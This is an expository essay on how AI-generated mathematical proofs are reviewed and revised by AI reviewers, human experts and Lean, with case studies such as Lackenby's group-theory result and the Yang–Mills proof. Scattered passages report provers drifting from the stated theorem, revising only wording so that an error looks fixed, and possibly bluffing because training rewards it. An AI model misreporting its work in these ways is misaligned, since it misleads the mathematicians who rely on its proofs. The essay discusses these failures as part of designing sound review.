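# Expert review and revision of AI-generated mathematical proofs

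## How a review-and-revision loop works

In a review-and-revision loop, an AI system (the *prover*) writes a proof, a *reviewer* checks it for faults and comments on it, and the prover revises the proof in response. The reviewer may be a human expert or another AI system. One pass through draft, review, feedback and revision is a *round*.

AI provers now produce drafts much faster than mathematicians can referee them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, the company withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen.

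### What a proof has to do

A proof is a sequence of statements ending in the theorem, each of which is an assumption, a known result, or a valid inference from earlier statements. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof works. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, explain that this is because a doubter can in principle require the author to spell out the argument until every step is visibly a correct use of the axioms and the rules of logic. For example, in 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Very few mathematicians believed this, and he readily withdrew the claim once he saw a subtle flaw in his argument.

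Almost nobody writes proofs at that level of detail. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out in *Thinking Machines* that even highly rigorous prose leaves out much of the logic. Rigour in the everyday sense therefore has to mean that a reader could restore what is missing. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) sets out Hamami's precise version of this idea, in which every inference in a rigorous proof breaks down into immediate inferences that fit accepted rules, and one can routinely translate the whole proof into a formal language that a program can check. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) objects that this gets the relationship between rigour and formalizability backwards. It argues that mathematicians reached their present standards by making errors, finding them and coming to understand the subject better,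 so looking for errors is part of how proofs justify anything. The dispute matters for who should review proofs, because a program could eventually do most of the checking if rigour is translatability, but this is much less clear if rigour is tied to understanding.

An *error* is a false statement, an invalid inference, or a theorem applied where its hypotheses fail. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) mentions the many failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that assume that a property of the zeta function that holds in one region also holds in a neighbouring strip. A *gap* is a necessary step that the draft does not justify, whether or not the step is true. Typically the author proves A and then asserts without proof that A implies B. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap. An *expository omission* is also a missing derivation and can look the same on the page,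 but a competent reader can supply it without changing the claim.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tell their AI reviewer to separate gaps from omissions by asking whether the rest of the proof depends on a step and whether a competent reader could fill it in by standard methods. A step is a critical gap if the proof depends on it and such a reader could not fill it in. Their instructions add that a gap can be real even when the conclusion is true, so finding that a derivation is missing does not show that the conclusion is false.

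The test relies on the idea of a competent reader, but competent readers sometimes disagree. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) describes how Scholze and Stix examined Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture and concluded that one corollary did not follow in the way he intended. Mochizuki has replied at much greater length but has not convinced them or much of the profession.

An *incomplete check* leaves open whether the proof is correct. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), whose author worked with an AI prover, reports that the author checked the theorem statement, the overall architecture, the main reductions and the chain of dependencies, but that no human has yet rederived every long local argument line by line. The paper treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further, never as proof. Mathematicians tolerate similar gaps in human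 work. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* cites interviews with mathematicians suggesting that steps nobody has verified are not necessarily rare in published proofs, and are mostly innocent. It would be risky to assume the same of AI drafts, because experienced readers rely on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument, and a prover can produce text that looks flawless but includes the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

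### Language models and proof checkers

The prover in most of these loops is a large language model. Liu describes such a model as a function that takes a finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To write a proof, the model samples a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. Training sets the model's parameters, first through next-token prediction on a huge body of text and later, as Asperti and colleagues explain, through worked examples and rewards for good output. The parameters stay fixed during an ordinary review loop. The loop adds the reviewer's comment to the text the model reads, and the model continues from there to write the next draft. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the loop's designer has to decide what to include.

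A formal proof checker is a program that accepts only proofs written in an artificial language with exact rules, and it tests every inference against those rules. In Lean, a widely used checker, a small trusted core called the kernel does the checking, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. People usually write these proofs interactively, one command at a time, and the system shows the remaining subgoals after each command. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement has the same meaning as the informal theorem (its *faithfulness*).

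### One round, step by step

A round needs an exact statement before proving starts. Liu advises against loose notation and, where the statement may be false, recommends asking the prover to "prove or disprove" it. Rethlas, a proving system Liu helped build, requires every draft to end with the theorem in its original wording. This guards against *statement drift*, an undisclosed change in what the prover is proving. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench of the same name that settles the statement by conversation. In the paper's walkthrough, a user wants upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem. The system asks which variant, and whether any new bound would do or only a sharp one, and begins work after the user has approved written goals. This precaution is reasonable because Aletheia, a prover also from Google DeepMind,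 tends to misinterpret a question wherever there is room for ambiguity, according to its developers, quoted in InfoQ (2026).

Consider this claim from a first course in analysis: if f₁, f₂, f₃, … are continuous functions on the interval [0,1], and at every point x the values fₙ(x) approach a number f(x), then f, the *pointwise limit*, is continuous.

Next comes the draft, and its layout affects how easily anyone can comment on it. Rethlas writes a blueprint, a paper-like file of lemmas, each with its own statement and proof. *MathCoPilot* (2026) makes the blueprint a shared document: the mathematician edits the proposed strategies, selects one, and can hand any single claim to the prover. For the pointwise-limit claim a short draft is enough. The prover fixes a point x and a tolerance ε > 0, and for any other point y splits the difference into three terms:

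|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(y)| + |fₙ(y) − f(y)|

The functions converge at x and at y, so the prover picks one n that makes both |f(x) − fₙ(x)| and |fₙ(y) − f(y)| smaller than ε/3. Because this fₙ is continuous, |fₙ(x) − fₙ(y)| is also smaller than ε/3 once y lies within some distance δ of x. The three terms add up to less than ε, and the prover concludes that f is continuous.

*At the Limits of Computability* (2026), a project on small programs that run for extremely long times, uses the same language model to draft a proof and then review it, with one prompt for criticising the mathematics and another for criticising the clarity. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that while building Aletheia, they found that a model recognises flaws it had overlooked once they separate the draft from the reasoning that led to it. They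 speculate that this may be because training rewards bluffing, or because a long reasoning trace acts as misleading support for a wrong answer.

This is an argument for review in a *fresh context*, by an AI instance that sees the draft and its references but not how the draft was produced. Rethlas does this by using a new AI reviewer for every submission. The AI co-mathematician keeps the same AI reviewers from round to round. A reviewer with its earlier comments can check whether the prover answered them, but it loses some of the independence of a fresh reading.

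A useful reviewer says where the fault is. Under the protocol in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), an AI reviewer that rejects a proof must give evidence of the problem and its location in the text. In the pointwise-limit draft, the problem is the choice of n, which depends on y. Continuity at x requires one δ that works for every y within δ of x. The draft chooses n based on y and then δ based on fₙ, so a different y may need a different n and therefore a different δ.

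The sequence fₙ(x) = xⁿ illustrates the problem. At x = 1 every fₙ equals 1. At any y below 1, yⁿ shrinks to 0 as n grows, so f(y) = 0 and |fₙ(y) − f(y)| = yⁿ. Making this less than 0.1 takes n = 22 at y = 0.9, n = 230 at y = 0.99 and n = 2302 at y = 0.999. The required n grows without limit as y approaches 1, so no single n works for all the points near 1. The step from "for each y there is an n" to "one n works for every y" is therefore invalid, which makes it an error by the definitions above.

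Reviewers also make mistakes, including *false objections*, which are complaints about correct steps. In Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, one AI agent therefore proposes possible errors and another labels each one not real, minor or substantial. If an objection uses a counterexample, the second agent must confirm that the counterexample satisfies every assumption of the claim. The powers xⁿ satisfy the assumptions, since each is continuous and they converge at every point of [0,1]. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also checks whether the reviewer's complaints are valid, and discards unclear cases or sends them to human experts.

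Feedback can be more or less specific. A reviewer of the draft above could say only that the proof fails, point to the choice of n, supply xⁿ as a test case, or also propose a repair. Rethlas returns a report with a summary, lists of critical errors and gaps, and some repair hints. A precise comment means the prover doesn't have to search for the error, but a repair hint also influences the next draft and may be wrong.

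The prover then reasons again. In Rethlas, the prover's context carries over between rounds and includes partial progress and dead ends, so it can avoid repeating failed approaches. The same record can also keep the prover working on a bad idea. Aletheia has a separate reviser, which receives drafts that need only minor fixes, according to a flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026). A revision of the pointwise-limit draft could fix the problem raised in the objection, or it could only change the wording so that the problem appears fixed.

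After the prover revises a proof, the reviewer has to recheck either the altered passage or the whole proof. Checking only the passage takes less work, but other steps may have relied on what the prover changed. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, stores its work as a network of small results and records their dependencies, so revoking one result also removes everything built on it.

Finally, the loop needs a rule for stopping. Rethlas stops when the AI reviewer reports zero critical errors and zero gaps, and *At the Limits of Computability* requires top marks from both AI evaluators. Most designs also need a way to stop without approval. The AI co-mathematician requires every AI reviewer to approve, but if the review stalls, it marks the work as unfinished and alerts the user. Aletheia runs until its reviewer approves or it reaches a preset limit, so it may return no solution. Feng and colleagues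 report that, on a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. The rest had passed Aletheia's own review but were still wrong. A flawed proof that a reviewer passes is a *false acceptance*, which is possible whenever a loop stops because a reviewer finds no more problems.

### Who should review

One view is that a human expert should take part in every round. Zheng and colleagues argue that AI systems for mathematics should have a human in the loop by default, because the mathematician knows which question is worth asking and can steer during the work. *Iteris* (2026), on a system for computational mathematics, offers some support from experience. Experts still had to separate correct arguments from unsupported steps, and the paper concludes that the loop shifts human effort without removing it.

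A rival view is that, because experts are scarce, they should read only the proofs that pass automated review. Nie and colleagues want automated reviewers to filter out as many bad proofs as possible while discarding very few good ones. On this view, an expert who comments on every early draft spends hours on proofs that a machine could have rejected.

The remaining view is that a formal proof checker should decide whether a proof is correct. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) pairs Rethlas, which wrote a prose proof of an open problem in algebra, with Archon, which translated that proof into Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes the human as a verifier rather than a creator, with the Lean kernel guaranteeing correctness in a way no language model can.

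These positions overlap in practice, and hardly anyone proposes removing experts entirely. They differ on which errors each kind of reviewer catches and whether a reviewer's comments help the prover more than a fresh attempt would. They also differ on whether repeated revision removes errors or only makes them harder to see, and on how using a reviewer's verdicts to train the prover affects the reviewer's reliability.

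## The case for an expert in every round

A flawed draft may still contain the idea that solves the problem. An AI reviewer is right to reject such a draft, but the rejection doesn't show whether the draft is worth saving. That depends on whether the missing step follows from a known result, whether a weaker version of the step would do, and whether the same approach has failed before. An expert in the area often knows these things but couldn't have written them all into a prompt beforehand. If experts read only the drafts that pass automated review, they miss the rejected drafts they could have repaired.

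Bringing the expert in early can also save work. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, an essay by machine learning theorists who wrote a 50-page paper with AI agents in three weeks, puts the share of correct AI proofs at perhaps three-quarters. This estimate is an impression, not a count. When a proof was wrong, a user who could identify the error could often work towards a correct version, but if the error stayed in, further work often led to a dead end. As a rough illustration, suppose a theorem needs four lemmas in a row, and each AI proof has a 75% chance of being correct, independently of the others. All four are then correct only about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). If an expert checks each lemma before the prover builds on it, an error wastes only the work on that lemma, whereas a review at the end may find that everything after the first error has to be discarded.

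Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery*, divide the work this way. They used language models to study Grover's quantum search algorithm as an optimization problem on a curved space. The experts kept control of the problem and its assumptions, and treated the model's output as raw material. Li and colleagues think that testing a conjecture before trying to prove it is one of the hardest phases to hand over to a model. A model can propose tests and write the code for them, but someone still has to judge whether a hidden assumption remains. They add that nobody has tested the workflow beyond their case studies.

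### How the AI co-mathematician involves its user

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which the company gave to a small group of mathematicians in 2026, is the most developed system built on this view. It runs on standard Gemini models with no special training. The user talks to a project coordinator, an AI agent (a language model with tools and its own task). Once the user approves the written goals, the coordinator opens one or more workstreams for each. Every workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The workstreams run in parallel, so one can try to prove a statement while another tries to disprove it. The user can message the project coordinator at any time to change direction.

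Each workstream produces a working paper, and its persistent panel of AI reviewers checks the logic, references and code output. Margin notes record where claims came from. In the moving-sofa walkthrough, for example, one note attributes a search method to the user and a numerical bound of 2.2195 to a published paper. Notes and highlighting mark passages where the review has stalled, so that a mathematician knows where to look first. The marks also matter because language models typeset bad arguments as neatly as good ones, and Zheng and colleagues observe that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with rigour.

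The agents ask for help when they get stuck. In the same walkthrough, a program that searches possible sofa shapes is too slow, and an AI reviewer keeps rejecting it. The project coordinator tells the user what has failed and asks for a better way to rule out cases early. The user suggests one from topology and asks for more workstreams on other bounding strategies. The failed attempt stays in the project's files, where the user and the agents can consult it.

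AI reviewers handle most of the rounds, so the expert doesn't comment on every draft. This is more moderate than "an expert in every round" suggests, and probably more practical.

### Lackenby and the rejected proof

The best evidence for this view comes from Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who used the system on Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The problem concerns presentations, which describe a group by listing generators and the relations (equations) they satisfy. A finite presentation of a finite group is *just finite* if removing any one of its relations leaves an infinite group.

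The group with two elements has a presentation with a single generator a and the relation a² = 1. Without that relation, the powers of a are all different and the group is infinite, so this presentation is just finite. Another presentation uses the same generator with the relations a⁴ = 1 and a⁶ = 1, which together force a² = 1. Removing a⁴ = 1 leaves a group with six elements, and removing a⁶ = 1 leaves one with four. Both are finite, so this presentation is not just finite. The problem is whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation.

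Lackenby typed in the problem. The system confirmed its meaning and opened two workstreams, one to prove the statement and one to disprove it. An agent ran a computer search for presentations that are not "just finite" and found two. Its workstream turned these into a general method for producing more. The workstream's coordinator noted that this didn't refute the statement, since a group with one unsuitable presentation may have another that works, as the two-element group does. The coordinator wrote up the results with a sharper conjecture and sent the report for review.

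During the discussion that followed, one of the AI reviewers noticed a method that could prove the original statement. The workstream switched to writing up that proof. An AI reviewer then found a flaw in it, and the system marked the proof as incorrect.

Lackenby read the rejected draft anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it. When he read the reviewer's criticism, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. He told the system how, and it wrote a complete proof that every finite group has a just finite presentation. He then generalised the result, added examples, uploaded his own version and asked for one more review. That review found two minor issues, which he fixed.

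An AI reviewer proposed the method and an AI reviewer located the fault. Lackenby recognised that the approach was good, supplied the missing step, and later generalised the statement. This supports the case for expert involvement, because the draft had failed review and it took someone who knew the area to see that it was nearly a proof. But Lackenby didn't need to be present in the earlier rounds. A system that ran by itself and then showed him its best rejected drafts, with the reasons for rejection, might have done as well. Nobody knows whether the prover would eventually have filled the gap without him, because nobody tested it.

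The other two cases that Zheng and colleagues describe depended on the human mainly at the start. Gergely Bérczi wanted to prove conjectures that certain coefficients are positive and log-concave (the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours). He uploaded a note with background, known methods and a hint from his earlier experiments with another AI system. An agent's calculations showed that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, so the workstream changed the statement before seeking a new proof. The system produced proofs of two conjectures, which people were still reviewing in detail when the paper appeared. Semon Rezchikov asked a technical question in Hamiltonian dynamics and provided relevant papers and an exact formulation. The key lemma in the system's answer was checked carefully and needed no repair.

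### What experts had to supply in 2025

Experts had to contribute more a year earlier. In *Mathematical Research with GPT-5*, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025) reported an experiment with the Malliavin–Stein method, which measures how far a random quantity is from a normal distribution. They started from a theorem that certain sums approach the normal distribution and asked GPT-5 to prove how fast they do so. The model chose suitable tools but relied on a false covariance formula that would have invalidated the proof, and corrected it only after the researchers challenged it. In a related problem with Poisson randomness, they also had to point out a useful inequality that the model had overlooked.

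*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller record. It covers a problem in homogenization, which replaces a material that has a fine repeating structure with a uniform material that behaves almost the same. Here the material is elastic and contains a grid of tiny incompressible fluid inclusions, spaced ε apart. The task was to find the equation that holds as ε shrinks to zero, and to show that its solution differs from the true one by at most a constant times ε^α, for some α to be determined.

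AI Mathematician, the system they used, has one agent that proposes lemmas with proofs, several that check them independently, and one that revises. Any one of the checkers can reject a proof. On its own, the system had left a substantial gap in this problem. The researchers then split the problem into six parts and worked through them with the system, intervening as little as they could. They produced a nearly seventeen-page proof that α = 1/2 works.

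| Part of the problem | AI Mathematician | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the large and small scales | Made repeated errors in the algebra | Derived it by hand |
| Equations for one repeating cell, and the limit equation | Set up the cell incorrectly | Constructed and derived both by hand |
| The limit equation has exactly one solution | Found and applied suitable theorems | Corrected and refined the details |
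| Ellipticity (a condition that keeps the limit equation well behaved) | Gave a nearly complete proof | Also derived it themselves |
| Size of the error | Found the right approach | Split up the task, supplied the form of the error and refined the proof |
| Regularity of the cell solution | Proposed the property and eventually proved it | Saw that the error bound needed it and supplied theory |

The researchers call their procedure a cycle of feedback, revision and re-reasoning. An expert separates the sound parts of the output from the unsound and puts corrections into the next prompt. The sound parts go back in as lemmas that the prover may use. In the work on the error bound, AI Mathematician proved one useful estimate and gave a thin argument for another. The experts combined the two into a new lemma, convinced themselves by hand that it was true, and asked the system to prove it, which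 it did. In the equations for a single cell, a human found that the system had wrongly required the elastic material to be incompressible as well as the fluid.

The regularity step best shows why an expert might be needed. AI Mathematician had produced a convincing proof of the error bound. On a closer reading, the experts found that it assumed without proof a property of the solution to the cell equations, roughly that its rate of change stays bounded. This was a gap in the sense defined earlier. The expert thought the property was true and asked the system to prove it, but the system failed. The expert then offered three sets of tools without knowing whether any would work. The system succeeded with Schauder theory, which controls how smooth the solutions of such equations are.

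Liu and colleagues write in their overview that the expert gave the system only the definitions of the tools, with no hints about the procedure. But the prompts they print later also contain a series of lemmas adapted to this problem, and one prompt gives part of the derivation of a key inequality. The two descriptions may refer to different attempts, but a reader who saw only the overview would overestimate what the system did by itself. The experts also ran the same queries several times and kept the best answers, so we can't separate the effect of their comments from the effect of trying again.

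Stronger models can take over some of this human work. AI Mathematician used o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the experts did the scale separation by hand because these models kept getting the algebra wrong, although the researchers rated that part of the problem as easy. Such work is therefore a weak reason for wanting an expert in the loop. A better reason is that an expert can recognize when a plausible argument rests on an unproved property and have a sense of which theory might prove it.

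### Directing a proof without checking all of it

By August 2026 the division of labour had changed. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* studies how many steps a random walk on the rotations of n-dimensional space takes to get close to uniformly random. Each step picks two of the n coordinate axes at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. The rotations form a space of dimension N = n(n − 1)/2, and each step adds one random angle, so fewer than N steps can't be enough. Earlier work had shown that order n² log n steps suffice. The paper claims that order n² steps are enough, which would remove the logarithm.

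The author supplied the problem, the source papers, the target of n² and the strategic direction, and decided which routes and claims to keep. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, explored proofs, did long tensor calculations and tracked how the results depended on each other. It also searched for counterexamples to proposed intermediate lemmas, which led to the removal of claims that were too strong. By the author's reconstruction, finding and organising the proof took about three days, and repairing defects and checking consistency about one more.

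An expert directed this work throughout, but the line-by-line human check was still incomplete when the author posted the proof on 29 August. The author could guide every round without checking every line, because judging whether a route looks promising takes far less time than rederiving a long technical estimate. The case supports the claim that an expert can steer a prover towards a strong result, provided the result holds up, but not the claim that the expert's presence makes the proof reliable.

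*Iteris* describes more limited involvement that did catch an error. The system, which used GPT-5.5, worked on two open problems for over a hundred iterations each. One problem compares two methods for solving large systems of linear equations, conjugate gradient and randomized coordinate descent. The system worked out which method performs better as the number of unknowns grows. The human researchers asked how quickly the advantage appears, which the system had not addressed.

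The first drafts that answered it claimed, without proving it, that the ratio between the amounts of computation the two methods need shrinks like a negative power of n. Their argument showed only that, for each fixed number d, the chance that conjugate gradient finishes within d steps goes to zero. The number of steps therefore grows without limit, but possibly much more slowly than the power of n that the claimed rate requires. Like the pointwise-limit draft, these drafts relied on a result that holds for each fixed value, when the conclusion needed uniform control.

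The final theorem is weaker. It bounds the ratio by a constant times 1/bₙ, where bₙ is any sequence that goes to infinity slowly enough for bₙ log(1 + bₙ) to be negligible compared with log n. This bound shrinks very slowly, since log n is only about 14 when n is a million. The change is still a correction, because the authors openly replaced the claim with one they could prove. Humans changed the statement and did at least part of the work of finding the fault. In its discussion, the paper credits human inspection with the discovery, but its account of the run describes a review stage that found the problem after a human asked what the argument had really proved.

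The other problem needed less from the experts. The question was whether a standard procedure for selecting columns from a matrix always makes a numerically stable choice. Iteris tried to prove that it does, got stuck at the first nontrivial case, and used the reason for the failure to build a counterexample. The construction was correct but the proof was hard to follow, so the researchers reorganised it. They also checked that the version verified in Lean meant the same as the theorem in the paper. The experts did not have to correct the mathematics, so review at the end would have been enough.

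In these accounts, AI agents found the counterexamples, while the experts mostly judged which question to ask, which approach to keep and which step lacked support.

### Editing the plan before the proof exists

MathCoPilot lets the mathematician intervene before there is a full draft. Its blueprint is a chart of the steps in a proof, with arrows for logical dependence and labels that mark each step as open, in progress or verified. The mathematician can edit any step directly. If a step is too hard for the prover, the mathematician can ask for a blueprint of that step alone, and repeat this until the pieces are easy enough. The system also keeps a Lean version of the proof with placeholders for the missing parts, and fills them in as it proves each step.

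This arrangement should save experts time, since rejecting a bad strategy takes minutes, while refereeing a long proof based on it may take days. The experiment in *MathCoPilot* tests only whether the full system can solve problems on which GPT-5.4 had failed. Of twelve such problems, Lean accepted proofs of nine on the first pass and of a tenth after the system had broken the difficult steps into smaller ones.

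The tenth problem is to determine how a certain integral behaves as a parameter x grows. The benchmark's answer is −0.10·e^(3.98x)/x, with rounded constants. The true exponent is about 3.9807x, so the ratio of the true value to the benchmark's formula contains a factor of roughly e^(0.0007x), which grows without limit. The formula is therefore false as an exact statement about large x. The system changed the statement to use the exact constants and proved that, then separately proved that these constants are close to the rounded ones.

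That correction is good enough to have come from an expert, but the paper attributes it to the workflow, doesn't report what any mathematician contributed to the twelve runs, and leaves user studies to future work. The comparison also favours MathCoPilot, because GPT-5.4 had already failed on all twelve problems and the full system had more chances to solve them. The results are good evidence for breaking a proof into small steps that Lean can check, but they provide little evidence about whether a human should choose those steps.

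### Objections

All of this requires a user who knows the field. Lackenby agrees that the co-mathematician works best for someone familiar with the area, and sees little point in having it solve a problem he knows nothing about. This is reasonable for a specialist working in their own field, but less helpful to someone whose proof needs a result from a distant one, where an AI system's broad knowledge would be most useful. Relying on AI for proofs may also reduce the supply of experts over time. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* points out that researchers have traditionally learned to judge proofs by struggling through the details themselves, and that students who get their proofs from AI may not acquire this skill.

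Results varied even among professionals. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some testers found the co-mathematician less effective for their work, but give no numbers. Bérczi said that using it takes skill and expected large differences between mathematicians. Readers can't tell whether Lackenby's experience was typical without knowing how many people tried the system, on which problems and for how long. Zheng and colleagues also report that repeated AI review sometimes leaves an argument with errors that are harder to see, which demands more expertise from the user.

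The published cases are a biased sample. Nearly all of them are successes, and the people who describe them built the system, used it to prove their own theorem, or both. Google DeepMind's testers worked without supervision from the company's researchers, but the company still chose which stories to publish. Mathematicians rarely write papers about failed attempts to correct drafts. Liu and colleagues' report is more informative than most because it lists the parts where their system failed. Even so, none of these projects compared revision loops with and without an expert on the same flawed drafts, so none can show how much the expert's comments added.

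One result suggests that a good part of the benefit doesn't require an expert. Zheng and colleagues built a version of the co-mathematician that answers questions without human involvement, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested it on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19%. The system probably used more computation than the model alone, and the benchmark grades final answers, not proofs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI review. But the gain is large, and it came from parallel attempts, tools and automated review.

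A defender of expert involvement can fairly reply that benchmark problems, unlike most research problems, come with a precise statement and a known answer. In the cases above, experts often changed the question or the statement, which they can't do on a benchmark. But this supports having an expert available at a few decisive moments more than having one read every draft.

Zheng and colleagues note that a system can generate a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. If every round has to wait for an expert to finish, the process can move no faster than its slowest reviewer.

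## The case for automated reviewers first and experts last

Suppose an AI prover writes a 20-page draft every hour and an expert takes two days to check one. After a 40-hour week, there are 40 drafts and the expert has read two or three. If the problem is hard, most of the drafts are wrong, and the expert can't tell which to read first. AI reviewers could instead read every draft and give the expert only those that pass. Some of these AI reviews would waste computing, but rejecting a wrong draft can save the expert two days.

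Expert time already limits how well researchers can test these systems. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source proving system on 18 research projects from seven experts or groups of experts. Outside probability theory, they asked for an expert's check at most once per problem, even if the expert rejected the proof. They also didn't switch off each part of the system in turn across all 18 projects, because every variant would have produced more proofs for the volunteer experts to read.

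### A proof of 1,147 pages

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and giving it a rigorous foundation is part of a Millennium Prize problem. The proof in ordinary prose is 1,147 pages long. At two days per 20 pages, one expert would need about 115 working days to check it.

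A committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, kept the manuscript private while assessing it. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. By then they hadn't worked through all 1,147 pages, and they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. They had checked that a Lean version of about a million lines corresponded to the problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

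On 25 November, after much criticism of the secrecy, the committee released all the remaining OpenAI material it held and marked each item as unassessed. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, confirms in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the 1,147 pages are now public. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. He points out that the official problem statement excludes this form unless the solver also establishes further properties.

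A program had checked the inferences, so the committee could spend its limited time on the question that needed physicists, which was whether the theorem was the right one. Many AI proofs don't come with a formal version. Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, only around 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone has to read the prose of the others, which may be hard to follow. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

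### Aletheia and Rethlas

Aletheia repeatedly drafts, reviews and revises its work by itself. People see only what its own reviewer has approved, so they don't have to read every failed attempt. Liu lists some of the results: a paper in arithmetic geometry that Aletheia produced without human intervention, and solutions to four open problems from a collection of 700 that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, and a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six.

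Rethlas pairs a prover that remembers earlier rounds with a fresh reviewer for each draft. The prover needs the memory because most of what it learns never appears in a draft. Rethlas keeps separate, searchable notes on toy examples, counterexamples, failed approaches and reviewers' reports. When several proof plans have failed, the prover looks for their common obstacle and uses it to choose the next plans.

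A reviewer that shares the memory of the model that wrote the proof might supply reasons that the text omits, and Liu reports that asking a model to check its own work reduces errors only mildly. A fresh reviewer, without that memory, goes through even the smallest steps, looks for missing hypotheses, and checks that every outside result comes with its full statement and source.

In one run, the rule about outside results led to a faulty citation. Rethlas was working on a problem about algebraic groups (groups defined by polynomial equations) and needed a theorem from a book, but quoting it in full would have meant reproducing copyrighted text. The prover instead cited a related theorem from an online survey of the book, and that theorem's statement doesn't include the assertion the proof needed. The reviewer missed this, although checking citations was part of its job. Liu still counts the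 proof as correct, with one small mistake. It took 44 minutes, on a problem where GPT-5.5 Pro had given a wrong proof.

On harder problems, long proofs cause trouble for the loop. Rethlas keeps the whole proof in one file, which the prover rereads in every round, including long proofs of lemmas it only needs to quote. Two provers can't safely edit the file at the same time. In a test on matroids, which are combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence, Rethlas produced three drafts. Its own reviewer rejected all three, so no mathematician had to read them, but the problem remained unsolved.

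### Danus and its graph of facts

Danus solved that problem by dividing it among several provers. It stores results in a directed graph. Each node is a *fact*, a statement whose proof a fresh AI reviewer has accepted. An arrow from one fact to another means that the proof of the second uses the first. A prover working on a new proof loads only the statements it needs, and reads an old proof only to reuse its technique.

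Suppose fact A supports facts B and C, and the main theorem uses C together with an unrelated fact D. If A's proof turns out to be flawed, Danus revokes A and removes B, C and the theorem. D stays, because its proof never used A. In an ordinary paper, someone would have to trace the effects of the error by hand and could easily miss one. The procedure sometimes removes true statements, since B may have another proof, but a prover can then prove B again without A.

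Danus also divides power among its agents by limiting the tools each one can use. The main agent plans the work but can't submit facts. Workers submit facts but can't accept them. The reviewer decides what to accept but can't write to the shared notes. This is safer than a prompt telling an agent to stay within its role, because the agent may not follow it.

The matroid problem took seven workers about five days. They produced 3,157 accepted facts, with chains of dependence up to 54 facts long, and the main theorem needed 499 of them. If each of the 499 had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 39% (1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁹). Revocation doesn't help until someone finds the error. Liu acknowledges that Danus's reviewer occasionally accepts flawed proofs, and says this was a reason for developing a stricter one.

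Pharos, the successor to Danus, gives its workers larger tasks because the models have become stronger. In one run it reproved a well-known result in algebraic geometry in just under 20 hours. Its graph had 273 facts, including one that it revoked and then proved again, but the final proof used only four. A human reader would surely prefer four long facts to 499 short ones, although each long fact takes more checking.

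### QED and the choice of reviewer

QED at first used the same model to write proofs and to check them, in separate calls. The reviewer couldn't see the prover's reasoning, but An and colleagues report that it still tended to miss subtle flaws because it reasoned in the same way as the prover. Reviewing a draft in a fresh context doesn't remove the habits a model learned in training.

QED now reviews in two stages. The first compares the theorem word for word with the original problem, checks that the proof covers every part, and looks up each citation. It also checks the overall structure, which the prover has to set out as a tree of subgoals. Only drafts that pass go on to a step-by-step check of the logic. An and colleagues split the review because a single reviewer doing all these checks kept missing important problems.

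The prover must also tag the steps that are both original and difficult, and write them out in full. Models tend to explain the routine parts at length and pass over the hard part with a word like "clearly". In one experiment without the tags, the prover worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound.

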